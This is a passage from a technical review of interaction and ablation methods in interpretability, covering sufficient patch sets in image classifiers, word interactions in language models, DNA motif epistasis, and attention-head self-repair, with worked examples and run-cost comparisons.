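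Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, prove that if showing more of an image never undoes the classification, any set of patches whose removal changes the classification must include at least one patch from every sufficient set. In the four-patch example, the smallest sets whose removal changes the classification contain one patch from each pair.

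A minimal sufficient set doesn't prove that its patches interact. If ten patches each add a tenth of the output, any nine of them form a minimal sufficient set, although the model is additive. Two disjoint sufficient sets are stronger evidence of interaction. If the empty image gives an output near zero, each set in an additive model would contribute at least 90% of the original output. Together they would contribute at least 180%, which is possible only if other patches greatly reduce the output. But this argument assumes that the model is additive in probabilities, and a model that is additive in logits can still have two disjoint sufficient sets.

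### Structured Attention Graphs

Shitole and colleagues display the results as a Structured Attention Graph. The graph starts from three sets of patches chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows the smaller sets left after removing one patch, with the model's confidence for each. The removals continue until the confidence falls below 40%.

One graph shows why the VGG network labelled a seashore as a shopping cart. A fence on the shore looks like a cart, and the water reflects the fence. The network's confidence was 52% with only the fence visible and more than 83% with both the fence and its reflection. The reflection alone was not enough to produce the label. If the reflection added less than about 31 percentage points by itself, the two interact positively.

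The researchers searched all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with VGG. They compared beam search with a search through all combinations of the ten highest-weighted patches:

| Search | Average number of disjoint sets | Average number sharing at most one patch | Images with only one disjoint set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of ten patches | 1.56 | 3.16 | 87% |
| Beam search, width 3 | 1.72 | 4.18 | 84% |
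| Beam search, width 15 | 1.87 | 4.51 | 79% |

These figures are inconsistent, because at a width of 15 the paper gives two as the most common number of disjoint sets but also reports that 79% of images have only one. An independent run of the same search on a different network, ResNet50, supports the percentages over the averages. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) found only one disjoint set in 70% of 3,923 ImageNet images. The earlier paper's headline figure of about two disjoint sets per image is therefore probably too high. A better summary is that the search finds alternatives with no shared patches in roughly 20% to 30% of images.

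About 80% of images had a sufficient set of at most ten patches, or a fifth of the image. Revealing patches in the order given by Grad-CAM or I-GOS reached the same confidence within ten patches for only about half of the images.

Shitole and colleagues also tested whether the graphs help people predict a network's behaviour. Each participant saw ten photographs, with two partly hidden versions of each, and predicted which version would get the higher score for the original class. Guessing would give five correct answers on average. Of the 100 participants, 60 were split into three groups for the main comparison. Those given graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers, compared with 5.4 for those given I-GOS and 5.3 for those given Grad-CAM.

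The other 40 participants used reduced versions of the graphs, either without highlighting of the parts relevant to each answer or without the smaller sets. Both groups did significantly worse than those who used the full version. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, accuracy was 57% with no explanation, 66% with graphs but no highlighting, and 86% with graphs and highlighting, so the highlighting accounts for much of the gain. Participants took 70% longer with graphs than with heatmaps. The questions used images with several sufficient sets, where a single heatmap works least well, so the graphs' advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

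### Comparing architectures

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) used the sets to compare 13 networks on the same 5,000 ImageNet images. They ran beam search with a width of 5 and replaced hidden patches with blur. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the "sub-explanations", their term for the smaller sets that kept at least half of the original confidence.

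Suppose a set of four patches gives the full original confidence. If all four are necessary, removing any one reduces the confidence to zero, so there are no sub-explanations. If each patch adds a quarter of the confidence, any three keep 75% and any two keep 50%, so the four sets of three and six pairs make ten sub-explanations.

Some of the averages per image were:

| Network | Type | Minimal sufficient sets | Patches per set | Sub-explanations |
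|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older convolutional | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | Older convolutional | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Convolutional, newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with transformer features | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer taught by a convolutional network | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

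Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if it builds its confidence from many patches and losing a few only lowers it. They call a network disjunctive if any of several small sets of patches is enough for a confident prediction. In terms of the earlier examples, a disjunctive network is closer to AND within each set and OR between sets, while a compositional one is closer to additive. The name "compositional" is therefore confusing if you are looking for synergy, because a high count of sub-explanations means that the patches in a set depend less strictly on one another. The two labels aren't opposites, since ConvNeXt-T has both many small sets and many sub-explanations.

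Swin-T averaged about 24 times as many sub-explanations as ResNet50, but the number varies widely between images. A set of eight patches contains only 254 smaller non-empty sets, so 8.9 such sets could supply at most about 2,260 sub-explanations. Swin-T's average of 7,268 must therefore come partly from images with much larger sets, unless the method counts some smaller sets more than once. A median would better describe a typical image. The gap also appeared across several training runs, with three newly trained copies of Swin-T averaging 6,349 sub-explanations and three copies of a recent version of ResNet50 averaging 214.

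### Normalisation layers

To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time and retrained the networks. The largest effect came from changing the normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals to keep them in a manageable range. Batch normalisation rescales each channel (the output of one learned filter) separately, layer normalisation rescales all channels together, and group normalisation rescales groups of channels.

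| Version | ConvNeXt-T sub-explanations | Swin-T sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with layer normalisation | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Smaller area seen by each unit | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Smaller area and group normalisation | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Smaller area and batch normalisation | 673 | 943 |

Reducing the area each unit sees cut the count by about 40%. Switching from layer to batch normalisation then cut it by a further 78% in both networks, while accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate the prediction, and their measurements of channel activity fit that explanation.

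The result is fairly convincing because it holds for two very different designs, although the repeated training runs didn't include these modified versions. Teaching DeiT-S to imitate a convolutional network cut its count from 2,408 to 468 without replacing its layer normalisation, so normalisation isn't the only influence.

### What the search can miss or distort

The number of sets found is a lower limit on the number that exist, which can be far too large to list. Chockler and colleagues prove an upper bound of about 63 trillion minimal sufficient sets for 49 patches. A model that needs any 24 of 49 identical patches would reach this bound. Widening the beam finds more sets, but the importance map still determines where the search starts and which patches it tries. If the map gives one of two dogs almost no weight, the search may never try that dog's patches. The search can also discard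 part of a set whose patches only work together, because the output may not rise until the last one appears.

Coarse patches also miss some alternative sufficient sets. Chockler and colleagues built MultEX, which first ranks pixels by their influence on the classification. It then places circular windows on the image, enlarges or moves each one until the pixels inside give the right class, and removes the pixels that aren't needed. When MultEX and beam search on the grid both had to keep 90% of the original confidence, MultEX found at least two disjoint sets in 48% of the ImageNet images, compared with 30% for beam search. Its sets were also smaller, covering about 8% of the image instead of 14%. But a circular window, like a large occluding square, suits compact evidence better than distant parts that are sufficient only together.

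Finding more sets can expose a mistake that a single explanation would miss. For one photograph that ResNet50 labelled "racket", MultEX found two sufficient sets that included part of the racket and a third on the player's shorts. The set on the shorts gave slightly higher confidence.

The 90% threshold is relative to the original confidence, so a set can pass even when the model ranks another class higher. If the original confidence is 0.30, a set needs only 0.27. Chockler and colleagues argue that with a low enough threshold, any combination of patches would count as sufficient. They are right about low thresholds. At a threshold of 1%, the original class came first for only 2% of the ImageNet results they checked, but at 90% it came first for 94%. The objection applies more strongly to sub-explanations, which need to keep only half of the original confidence.

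Their default rule, that the original class must rank first, can be too lenient in another way. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet50 ranked "washbasin" first from only a few pixels, but with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. Requiring both the same top class and at least 90% of the whole image's confidence avoids both problems.

Showing more of an image can also lower the output, so disjoint sufficient sets don't guarantee that hiding a single patch causes only a small drop. A larger part of the washbasin photograph gave a confidence of 0.757, higher than the whole image. Adding at most 20 pixels to a set sufficient for "ladybug" changed the answer to "eft", a young newt. An ordinary occlusion map shows the actual single-patch drops. A set may also not be minimal even if removing any one patch lowers the output, because removing two might raise it again.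 Checking every smaller combination of patches in an eight-patch set takes 254 runs, or 255 with the empty image.

The choice of replacement can change the comparison between networks. When Jiang and colleagues used grey instead of blur, the sub-explanation count fell from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T, but only from 297 to 234 for ResNet50. Swin-T's count was therefore about 6 times ResNet50's, down from 24 times. Swin-T had needed larger sets than ResNet50 with blur, but with grey it needed smaller ones (6.99 patches against 7.65). The finding that transformers keep more confidence on partial sets therefore holds in this test, but the finding that they need larger sets does not.

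### Newer models

Researchers have tested larger and newer networks, but mostly for one sufficient set per image. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compares 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, including EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters. The researchers looked for small sets of pixels that were enough for the network to still rank the original class first, regardless of its confidence. The sets covered about 5% of the image for EVA Giant, 13% to 14% for three versions of ResNet152 and 23% to 25% for three Inception networks. These sizes show how little of the image is enough, but not how many other sufficient sets it contains. Kelly and colleagues leave comparing several sets per image across architectures to future work.

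Searches for several sets have used somewhat older networks. Chockler and colleagues included ConvNeXt-Large and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and found fewer alternatives in the transformer. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, applied beam search to superpixels with ResNet50, DenseNet and VGG19. They labelled the superpixels with object parts and combined the results into rules for a whole class, such as "head, wing and beak" or another sufficient combination. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) searches for sets of concepts instead of patches, using ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP. None of these studies repeats the sub-explanation count on a network as large as EVA Giant, so it is unclear whether the differences Jiang and colleagues found hold at that scale.

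## Applying the same tests to words, DNA and parts inside a model

The four-run contrast needs only parts that an investigator can hide and an output to measure, so it also works for words, positions in a DNA sequence and components of the network itself. The main difference is what "hidden" means. A placeholder can replace a word, but a DNA position always contains one of four letters, and removing a network component can change what later components do.

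### Words

Kang and colleagues introduce SPEX, their search for large combinations, with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Replacing "never" with a placeholder changes the classifier's verdict from positive to negative. Methods that score words separately mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, although the praise comes from the two together. Some invented scores for the positive class show the pattern:

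| | "fails" visible | "fails" hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **"never" visible** | 3 | −1 |
| **"never" hidden** | −2 | 2 |

Hiding "never" lowers the score by 5 and hiding "fails" lowers it by 4, but hiding both lowers it by only 1. The interaction is 3 − (−1) − (−2) + 2 = 8. The pair behaves much like the matching model, whose output is high when both regions are visible or both are hidden.

HotpotQA questions require information from several articles, and people have marked the sentences needed for each answer, so interactions can be checked against human judgement. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. On shorter inputs, Kang and colleagues found that the ten strongest interactions from SPEX contained a larger share of marked sentences than the ten strongest from three-way versions of Faith-Shap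 and the Banzhaf index. This measure gives full credit to any interaction made up only of marked sentences, so a method can score well without finding all the necessary sentences together.

Kang and colleagues also investigated a wrong answer GPT-4o mini gave to a modified trolley problem. In the usual problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In their version, the trolley is already heading away from the five, and pulling the lever may only cause physical strain. GPT-4o mini had to label the statement "You should not pull the lever" as true or false. The correct answer is "true", but it answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

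Shapley values attributed most of the failure to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which lowered the score for "true". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, then tested these words by replacing them with synonyms. Replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words cut the failure rate to almost zero.

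The original paper calls the interaction negative and the later article calls it a synergy. Both descriptions fit, because the interaction counts against "true" and so favours the wrong answer. But if the error required all four words, replacing "trolley" alone should have prevented it. The synonym results look more like redundancy, with the remaining words still enough to trigger the answer to the familiar puzzle. The results may differ because "tram", unlike a placeholder, preserves the meaning of "trolley". Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would show whether "trolley" matters, but the article doesn't report that test.

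### DNA positions

Many networks take a stretch of DNA and predict whether certain proteins, called transcription factors, will bind to it. These proteins help control genes and recognise short patterns of letters called motifs. The equivalent of occlusion is in silico mutagenesis, which replaces the letter at each position with each of the other three in turn and runs the model on every mutant. *Basset*, an early network that instead predicts how accessible a stretch of DNA is to such proteins, gives each position a loss score, the largest fall in the prediction that any change causes, and a gain score, the largest rise. The method remains in use. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* applies it to 80 positions in each promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls a gene, which takes 240 mutants per promoter.

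Single mutations can miss duplicate binding sites for the same reason that occlusion misses two dogs. *Global importance analysis* examines a network that predicts where the protein RBFOX1 binds to RNA, a close relative of DNA. One intact copy of the motif UGCAUG is enough for a high score, and so are several imperfect copies. If a sequence contained two intact copies, mutating only one would probably barely change the score.

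*Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) describes the direct solution, which is to mutate two features together and subtract the sum of their single effects from their joint effect. If the effects are measured as drops in the output, the result is the interaction with its sign reversed. Testing every pair this way takes many runs, because a sequence of 1,000 letters has 499,500 pairs of positions and each pair has nine double mutants, or about 4.5 million in total.

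Their method, Deep Feature Interaction Maps, avoids most of these runs:

1. Compute an importance score for every position in the original sequence with one backward pass through the network.
2. Mutate one position or motif, called the source.
3. Compute the importance scores again.
4. Subtract the new scores from the old ones. A large change at another position suggests that it interacts with the source.
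5. Repeat with the next source.

A 1,000-letter sequence needs only about 3,000 backward passes, even with all three mutations at every position. If the importance score were a single drop, the change in it would be exactly the four-run contrast, since it would compare what one feature adds when the other is intact with what it adds when the other is mutated. Greenside and colleagues mostly use DeepLIFT, which divides the credit for the output among the inputs. When a method divides credit equally, as the Shapley value does, the change for two features is half the interaction. In the OR model, for example, region B has a credit of 0.4 while A is present and 0.8 once A is gone. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.4, half the interaction of −0.8.

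One test used 60,000 artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. A third contained one or two copies of the ELF1 motif, a third one or two copies of SIX5, and a third both. The network identified the sequences with both motifs with 100% accuracy on new examples. Among the planted motifs, only ELF1–SIX5 pairs had strong interaction scores. The method also ignored two decoy motifs scattered through all three groups. Because the task was to detect two motifs together, it mainly tests synergy and doesn't show how well the method finds duplicate sites.

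Greenside and colleagues used a network trained on real binding data from human blood cells to study the motifs of GATA1 and TAL1, two proteins known to bind together. Interaction scores were significantly higher for the 13,004 motif pairs within 20 letters than for pairs further apart, although some strong interactions spanned about 70 letters. With so many pairs, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. The long-range interactions are more interesting because they agree with separate evidence that GATA1 mutations can affect TAL1 binding from up to 75 letters away.

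Biologists call interactions between mutations epistasis, and their terms can clash with the ones used for masks. *Quantitative-enhancer-FACS-seq (QeFS) reveals epistatic interactions among motifs within transcriptional enhancers* reports laboratory experiments on fruit-fly DNA and calls epistasis "synergistic" when a double mutation has a larger effect than multiplying the single effects would predict. For masks, a joint drop larger than expected is redundancy. The multiplicative prediction also measures interactions on a log scale, which can change the sign. Suppose each single mutation leaves 50% of the activity and the double mutation leaves 10%. Multiplying predicts 25%, so the effect is larger than expected and the interaction between log activities is −0.92. On the original scale, the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = +0.1.

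Researchers have recently also looked for interactions in attention weights, which control how much a network draws on one position when processing another. Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, consider Deep Feature Interaction Maps too computationally demanding and instead look for pairs of motifs with unusually high attention weights. They add a training penalty that concentrates attention on fewer pairs of positions, which made the detected interactions more precise on artificial sequences with 40, 60 or 80 kinds of interacting pair.

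But a high attention weight doesn't show that the output depends on the pair. In their main artificial datasets, each positive sequence contains three motif pairs, or six motifs, while each negative sequence contains one to three motifs. A network could do well by counting motifs, without learning which ones interact. Mutating a few high-attention pairs would test whether the network uses them jointly.

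Other researchers swap several DNA letters at once. *Multiple instance fine-mapping* takes two versions of the binding pattern for the protein ARID3A, one that raises the model's prediction and one that lowers it. It replaces the distinctive letters of each version with those of the other and runs the model again. This measures the joint effect of the letters, but showing that they interact would also require swapping them separately.

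A network may learn an interaction that doesn't exist in the cell. Finkelstein, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Look at the Loss*, warn that it is unclear how reliable the interactions predicted by such networks are. They built an artificial dataset to study how often networks learn false ones. Mutating the model's input can't show whether an interaction exists in the cell, because it tests only the model.

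### Units and attention heads

Ablation means removing a component from inside a network. Researchers may set the component's output to zero, replace it with an average, or copy in its output from another input. They often measure accuracy over a whole dataset, so an interaction describes the components' role across many inputs instead of one.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. They removed the 20 units in its first hidden layer one at a time, then in pairs. Removing the most important unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing one of the least important lowered it by 1.4. They call two units redundant if removing both has a stronger effect than the two single removals added together, which matches the sign convention for masks. For one pair,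 the network recognised more than half of all sixes with either unit removed, but not with both removed.

Accuracy can exaggerate this kind of redundancy. Two removals that each slightly lower the score for the right digit may change the answer only when combined, even if their effects on the score simply add up. Some removals improved accuracy. Removing unit 5 raised accuracy on fives by 3.14 points, removing unit 10 raised it by 0.45 points, and removing both raised it by 5.16 points. The interaction is +1.57 points, but calling it "synergy" would be misleading because both units reduce accuracy on fives.

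Large language models add another complication, because later layers can respond when an earlier part is removed. These models process text in a stack of layers, most of which contain several attention heads that move information between words. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer can cause another to compensate. This surprised them because it happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with damage.

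*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces how a model compensates for the removal of three "name mover" heads, which help it predict the right name in a sentence. Two heads that normally push against the name account for 39% of the compensation. They suppress words that the model is already likely to copy, so they push less once the name movers are gone. Other backup heads contribute little in the intact model but start to support the name after the removal.

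The two mechanisms give different patterns when an investigator removes both groups. In the invented scores below, the output is the lead of the right name over a wrong one:

| Other head | Both present | Name movers only | Other head only | Neither | Single drop of name movers | Single drop of other head | Joint drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
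| Suppressing | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

Both interactions are negative, but only the backup head can do what the name movers do. Its single drop is zero, so a map of single removals would not reveal its role. Removing the suppressing head raises the output, so its single drop is negative, which distinguishes it from a backup.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much the rest of a model compensates when each attention head is removed. It tests every head in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, across a million tokens (words or pieces of words). It compares the head's direct effect, the contribution to the output that doesn't pass through later layers, with the actual change after removal. If a head directly adds 1 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.6, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.4.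 To focus on cases where each head matters, the study averages over the 2% of tokens on which that head's direct effect is largest. It finds compensation for many heads in later layers, though usually only partial.

The drop in performance from removing only one such head therefore tends to understate what the head normally contributes, though it correctly measures how much the model loses without it. Finding out which other heads compensate requires removing them too.

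### Interactions among 96 heads

Testing every combination of heads is impossible in a large model, so Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX, which fits decision trees to the results of random removals. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and studied three layers (96 heads) at a time. They measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. For each group, they tested the removal of 5,000 random sets of heads, one set at a time, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

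They then used the fitted trees to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen by LASSO with single effects or by taking the best of 5,000 random sets. This held for all three groups of layers and at every number of heads tested. In 2026, Butler and colleagues added that removing heads in this way can even improve the model's accuracy on the task. Each of the 111 test questions is worth 0.9 percentage points, so small improvements could be due to chance.

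Heads in the first three layers acted largely independently. Interactions mattered more in later layers, and most were between heads in the same layer. Butler and colleagues call training examples redundant when their combined influence is less than the sum of the separate influences, which matches the convention for masks when the examples raise the output. But for attention heads they report only the squared size of the interactions, which removes the sign, so the increase in later layers could come from heads that can replace each other, heads that need each other, or both.

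Their replacement also creates some interaction between heads in the same layer. When they set heads to zero, they scale up the remaining heads in that layer to compensate, so removing one head changes the contribution of all the others. In an otherwise additive layer with 32 heads, about half of them removed at random, the squared pair terms created by this scaling add up to about 3% of the sum of the squared single-head effects. That is too small to explain a large increase, and the scaling applies to the early layers too.

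An exhaustive test can be practical when a layer has few attention heads. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) disables groups of four, six or eight heads to study how a model with eight heads per layer recovers from corrupted inputs. It plans three random groups of each size, although there is only one way to choose all eight. Testing all 256 combinations in a layer would reveal every interaction among its heads, whereas a few large groups mainly show how much damage the layer can tolerate.

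### Pairs and triples in a single-cell model

Different definitions of redundancy can lead to opposite descriptions of the same model. Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal signals into thousands of features, many of them linked to known biological processes. He removed features in four of the model's 18 layers and measured the effect on features in later layers. About 80% of the 52,116 strong effects were decreases. He concluded that features mostly carry necessary information, because in his account removing redundant information would free capacity and so increase other features.

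His follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, uses the ratio

|effect of removing all| / (sum of the |effects| of removing each)

and calls any ratio below 1 redundancy, although, as noted earlier, features that are all needed give such ratios too. True substitutes would give a ratio above 1. The study tested eight triples on 200 cells each and counted 5,000 effects on features in layer 17. Only seven had ratios above 1. The paper labels these seven "synergistic", but they are the only ones that fit redundancy in the sense used for masks.

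The choice of features may explain the low ratios. Each triple contains one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, all with the same or related biological labels. If the first drives the second and the second drives the third, removing any one breaks the chain, and removing the others as well has no further effect. A perfect chain gives a ratio of 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triples, while independent effects in the same direction give 1. The measured averages, about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples, lie between these values, as they would if some effects bypassed the chain.

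Kendiukhov's first study found such a chain. A DNA-damage feature in layer 0 drives another in layer 5, and that one drives a cell-division feature in layer 17. The layer 0 feature also affects the layer 17 feature when that pair is measured directly. He interprets this as a connection that bypasses layer 5, although part of the effect could pass through it.

The ratio can also fall below 1 when opposite effects cancel. If removing one feature raises a target by 1 and removing another lowers it by 1, removing both changes nothing, so the ratio is 0 even though the effects are additive. About a fifth of the strong effects in the first study were increases, so cancellation could affect some of the results.

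An investigator could distinguish a chain from substitutes by removing the layer 0 feature, then setting the layer 5 feature back to its original value. In a chain, this should largely restore the layer 17 feature. If the layer 0 and layer 5 features were substitutes, removing the layer 0 feature alone should have had little effect on the layer 17 feature.

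## Confirming an interaction and choosing a method by cost

Restoring a removed feature, as suggested for Geneformer, tests one alternative explanation for apparent redundancy. With image regions, the grey squares used for occlusion, the conversion to probabilities and sampling error can each produce an apparent interaction. Ruling them out takes between 20 and 800 runs.

### Five checks on a suspected pair

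1. Run the four masks for the pair directly, with hard edges, unrounded outputs and all other regions visible.
2. Repeat them in other contexts, with a few random regions hidden, then about half of them, then all of them.
3. Repeat them with a different kind of replacement.
4. Calculate the interaction in both logits and probabilities, which takes no extra runs.
5. Measure the same interaction for 19 randomly chosen pairs, about as far apart as the suspected one.

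Running the four masks matters most when the suspected interaction came from random masks or a fitted model. Thies and colleagues point out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of its fitted trees, which may differ from those of the network. If the suspected interaction came from hiding every pair with a fixed replacement, rerunning the masks gives the same number and can only catch software mistakes.

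An interaction that changes with context may still be real, as with the three interchangeable dogs, but any claim about it applies only to certain contexts.

Switching from grey to black is a weak test of whether the result depends on the replacement, because both add flat squares with sharp edges. Switching from grey to inpainting is a stronger test because it changes more. Shitole and colleagues found small sufficient sets in more images when they used blur instead of black, and they suspect that the edges of black patches lower the network's score.

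The random pairs show how large an interaction is when there is no reason to expect one. If the suspected pair is no different from the other 19, it has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the strongest interaction. Distance matters because neighbouring masks merge into one larger shape. Given an occlusion map, testing each random pair in the complete image takes one extra run. An investigator who has already hidden every pair can make 1,175 comparisons without any more runs. But a pair chosen because it had the strongest interaction always ranks first in that comparison, so it has to be compared again in other contexts or with another replacement. Testing 20 pairs in five contexts with two replacements takes at most 20 × 5 × 2 × 4 = 800 runs.

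Sarpong and Commey also recommend repeating an analysis on a network with randomised weights. If an interaction stays the same with random weights, it probably doesn't reflect anything the network learned.

### An example that fails one check

Suppose an investigator suspects that a dog's two ears are redundant for a classifier that decides between "dog" and "not dog". A is the left ear and B is the right ear, each in its own patch. The outputs below are invented, and they are logits except in the second row.

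| Test | Both visible | A only | B only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, grey | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | −0.3 |
| Same runs, as probabilities | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.971 | −0.012 |
| Ears, grey, two patches of grass also hidden | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Ears, black | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| Typical pair of grass patches, grey | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 | −0.3 |
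| Ears, inpainting | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0 |

The redundancy appears on both scales and in both contexts, and is stronger with black squares, but it fails the comparison with random pairs. Hiding one patch of grass barely changes the logit, but hiding two lowers it by 0.5, which gives the same interaction of −0.3 as hiding the ears. The interaction therefore comes from the grey squares, whose effect on the logit grows faster than their number.

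Inpainting supports this explanation because it makes the interaction disappear. The single-region drops of 0.6 and 0.4 remain, so the inpainting model did not just redraw the ears. The agreement between logits and probabilities was weak evidence, because at probabilities this high, even effects that are additive in logits look slightly redundant.

If the ears had shown −0.9 and the grass pairs −0.3, the difference of −0.6 would be a rough estimate of the ears' own interaction. An investigator who tested only the ears could not have separated the −0.6 from the −0.3.

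### What a faithfulness score shows

A fitted model such as a regression with pair terms predicts the network's output for any mask, so an investigator can test it on masks it has not seen. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the outputs)

A perfect fit scores 1, always guessing the mean output scores 0, and a fit worse than that scores below 0. Butler and colleagues test on 1,000 new masks per input, compared with 10,000 for SPEX.

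Butler and colleagues state that high faithfulness implies accurate Fourier coefficients. This is true of the coefficients as a whole. Over all masks at p = 0.5, the mean squared error equals the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. Any single coefficient can therefore be wrong by up to σ√(1 − R²), where σ is the standard deviation of the outputs. A pair's Banzhaf interaction is four times its coefficient, which gives

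largest possible error in a pair's interaction = 4σ√(1 − R²)

With σ = 0.3, the error for a single pair can be as large as 0.27 at an R² of 0.95, and still 0.12 at 0.99. Errors usually spread over many coefficients, so a typical pair is much more accurate, but you can't tell from R² which pairs are.

For example, suppose region C adds 0.8 to the output, and A and B add another 0.2 only when both are visible. A fit that leaves out the interaction between A and B has an R² of 0.985. A fit that gives the interaction the wrong sign, −0.2 instead of +0.2, has an R² of 0.94. C accounts for most of the variation in the output, so estimating C's effect well is enough for a high R².

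The score also depends on how the test masks are drawn. Baniecki and colleagues make this explicit by defining "p-faithfulness" for masks that show each part with probability p. In the earlier example with ten jointly needed regions, a fit that left out all ten scored 0.996 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, about 35% of masks show all ten, and the same fit scores −0.10. Anyone explaining the original image should therefore also test on masks that leave most of it visible.

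This also complicates comparisons between methods. Butler and colleagues mention that Shapley values can have a negative R² on uniformly random masks. This may be partly because Shapley values weight contexts differently from the test masks.

A good R² doesn't rule out artefacts from the replacement. In the example with the ears, a fit that gave every pair an interaction of −0.3 could predict the network's output under new grey masks very well. That would show only that the fit describes the network's response to grey squares, whereas the investigator wanted to know how image features interact.

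A more direct test compares the estimated interactions with exact ones, which Thies and colleagues compute by running every mask for problems with up to 25 parts. A 3×3 grid takes 512 runs, so an investigator can check whether a method recovers the exact interactions there before using it on a finer grid. Failure is a clear warning, though a method that works on nine large regions may still fail on 49 small ones.

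### Cost for one image with 49 patches

| Method | Runs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, including the original image | 50 | Single drops |
| Beam search, width 5 | About 340 to 580 | Several sufficient sets |
| Hiding every pair | 1,226 | Pair interactions in the complete image |
| ProxySPEX, at 8n log₂ n | About 2,200 | Interactions of several sizes, averaged over contexts |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 | One score per pixel |
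| Extremal perturbation | 9,600 forward and 9,600 backward | The best mask found for each of six areas |
| SPEX | About 21,600 | Interactions among up to about five patches |

The beam search figure is an estimate. With a width of 5 and the 15 extensions per set that Shitole and colleagues use, each added patch takes up to 75 runs. Average set sizes ranged from 5.5 to 8.8 patches in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of 13 networks. The first patch comes from an importance map, which takes additional compute. Running time varies widely between images, with a mean of 28 seconds and a standard deviation of 25 in Shitole and colleagues' results at a width of 15.

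The SPEX figure comes from Kang and colleagues' approximate formula, 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂(49). It is lower than the exact count of 27,648 because the formula allows for 28 flips instead of 35.

A backward pass to the image takes roughly as much compute as a forward pass, so extremal perturbation takes the equivalent of about 19,000 forward passes in total. The two RISE figures are the settings Petsiuk and colleagues chose for different networks.

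At 100 runs a second, an occlusion map takes half a second, hiding every pair takes about 12 seconds and SPEX takes about three and a half minutes. Methods with equal numbers of runs can still take different amounts of time, because some runs must wait for others. Occlusion, pair tests and random masks can run in parallel because their masks don't depend on earlier outputs. Beam search must finish each round before starting the next, and an optimised mask needs its 1,600 steps in sequence, although the six areas can run in parallel.

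The table's run totals don't include test masks. Testing ProxySPEX on 1,000 new masks raises its total from 2,200 runs to 3,200, and testing SPEX on 10,000 raises its total by almost half.

### Where to start

If about 150 runs are available, the first 100 can cover the occlusion map, the empty image and each region shown alone. The five regions with the largest difference between the drop when hidden and the gain when shown alone form a shortlist. Testing their ten pairs in both the complete and the empty image takes 20 more runs, and random pairs for comparison take another 19. Interactions of opposite sign can cancel and keep a region off the shortlist, so obvious repeats in the photograph, such as two dogs, belong on it whatever their scores.

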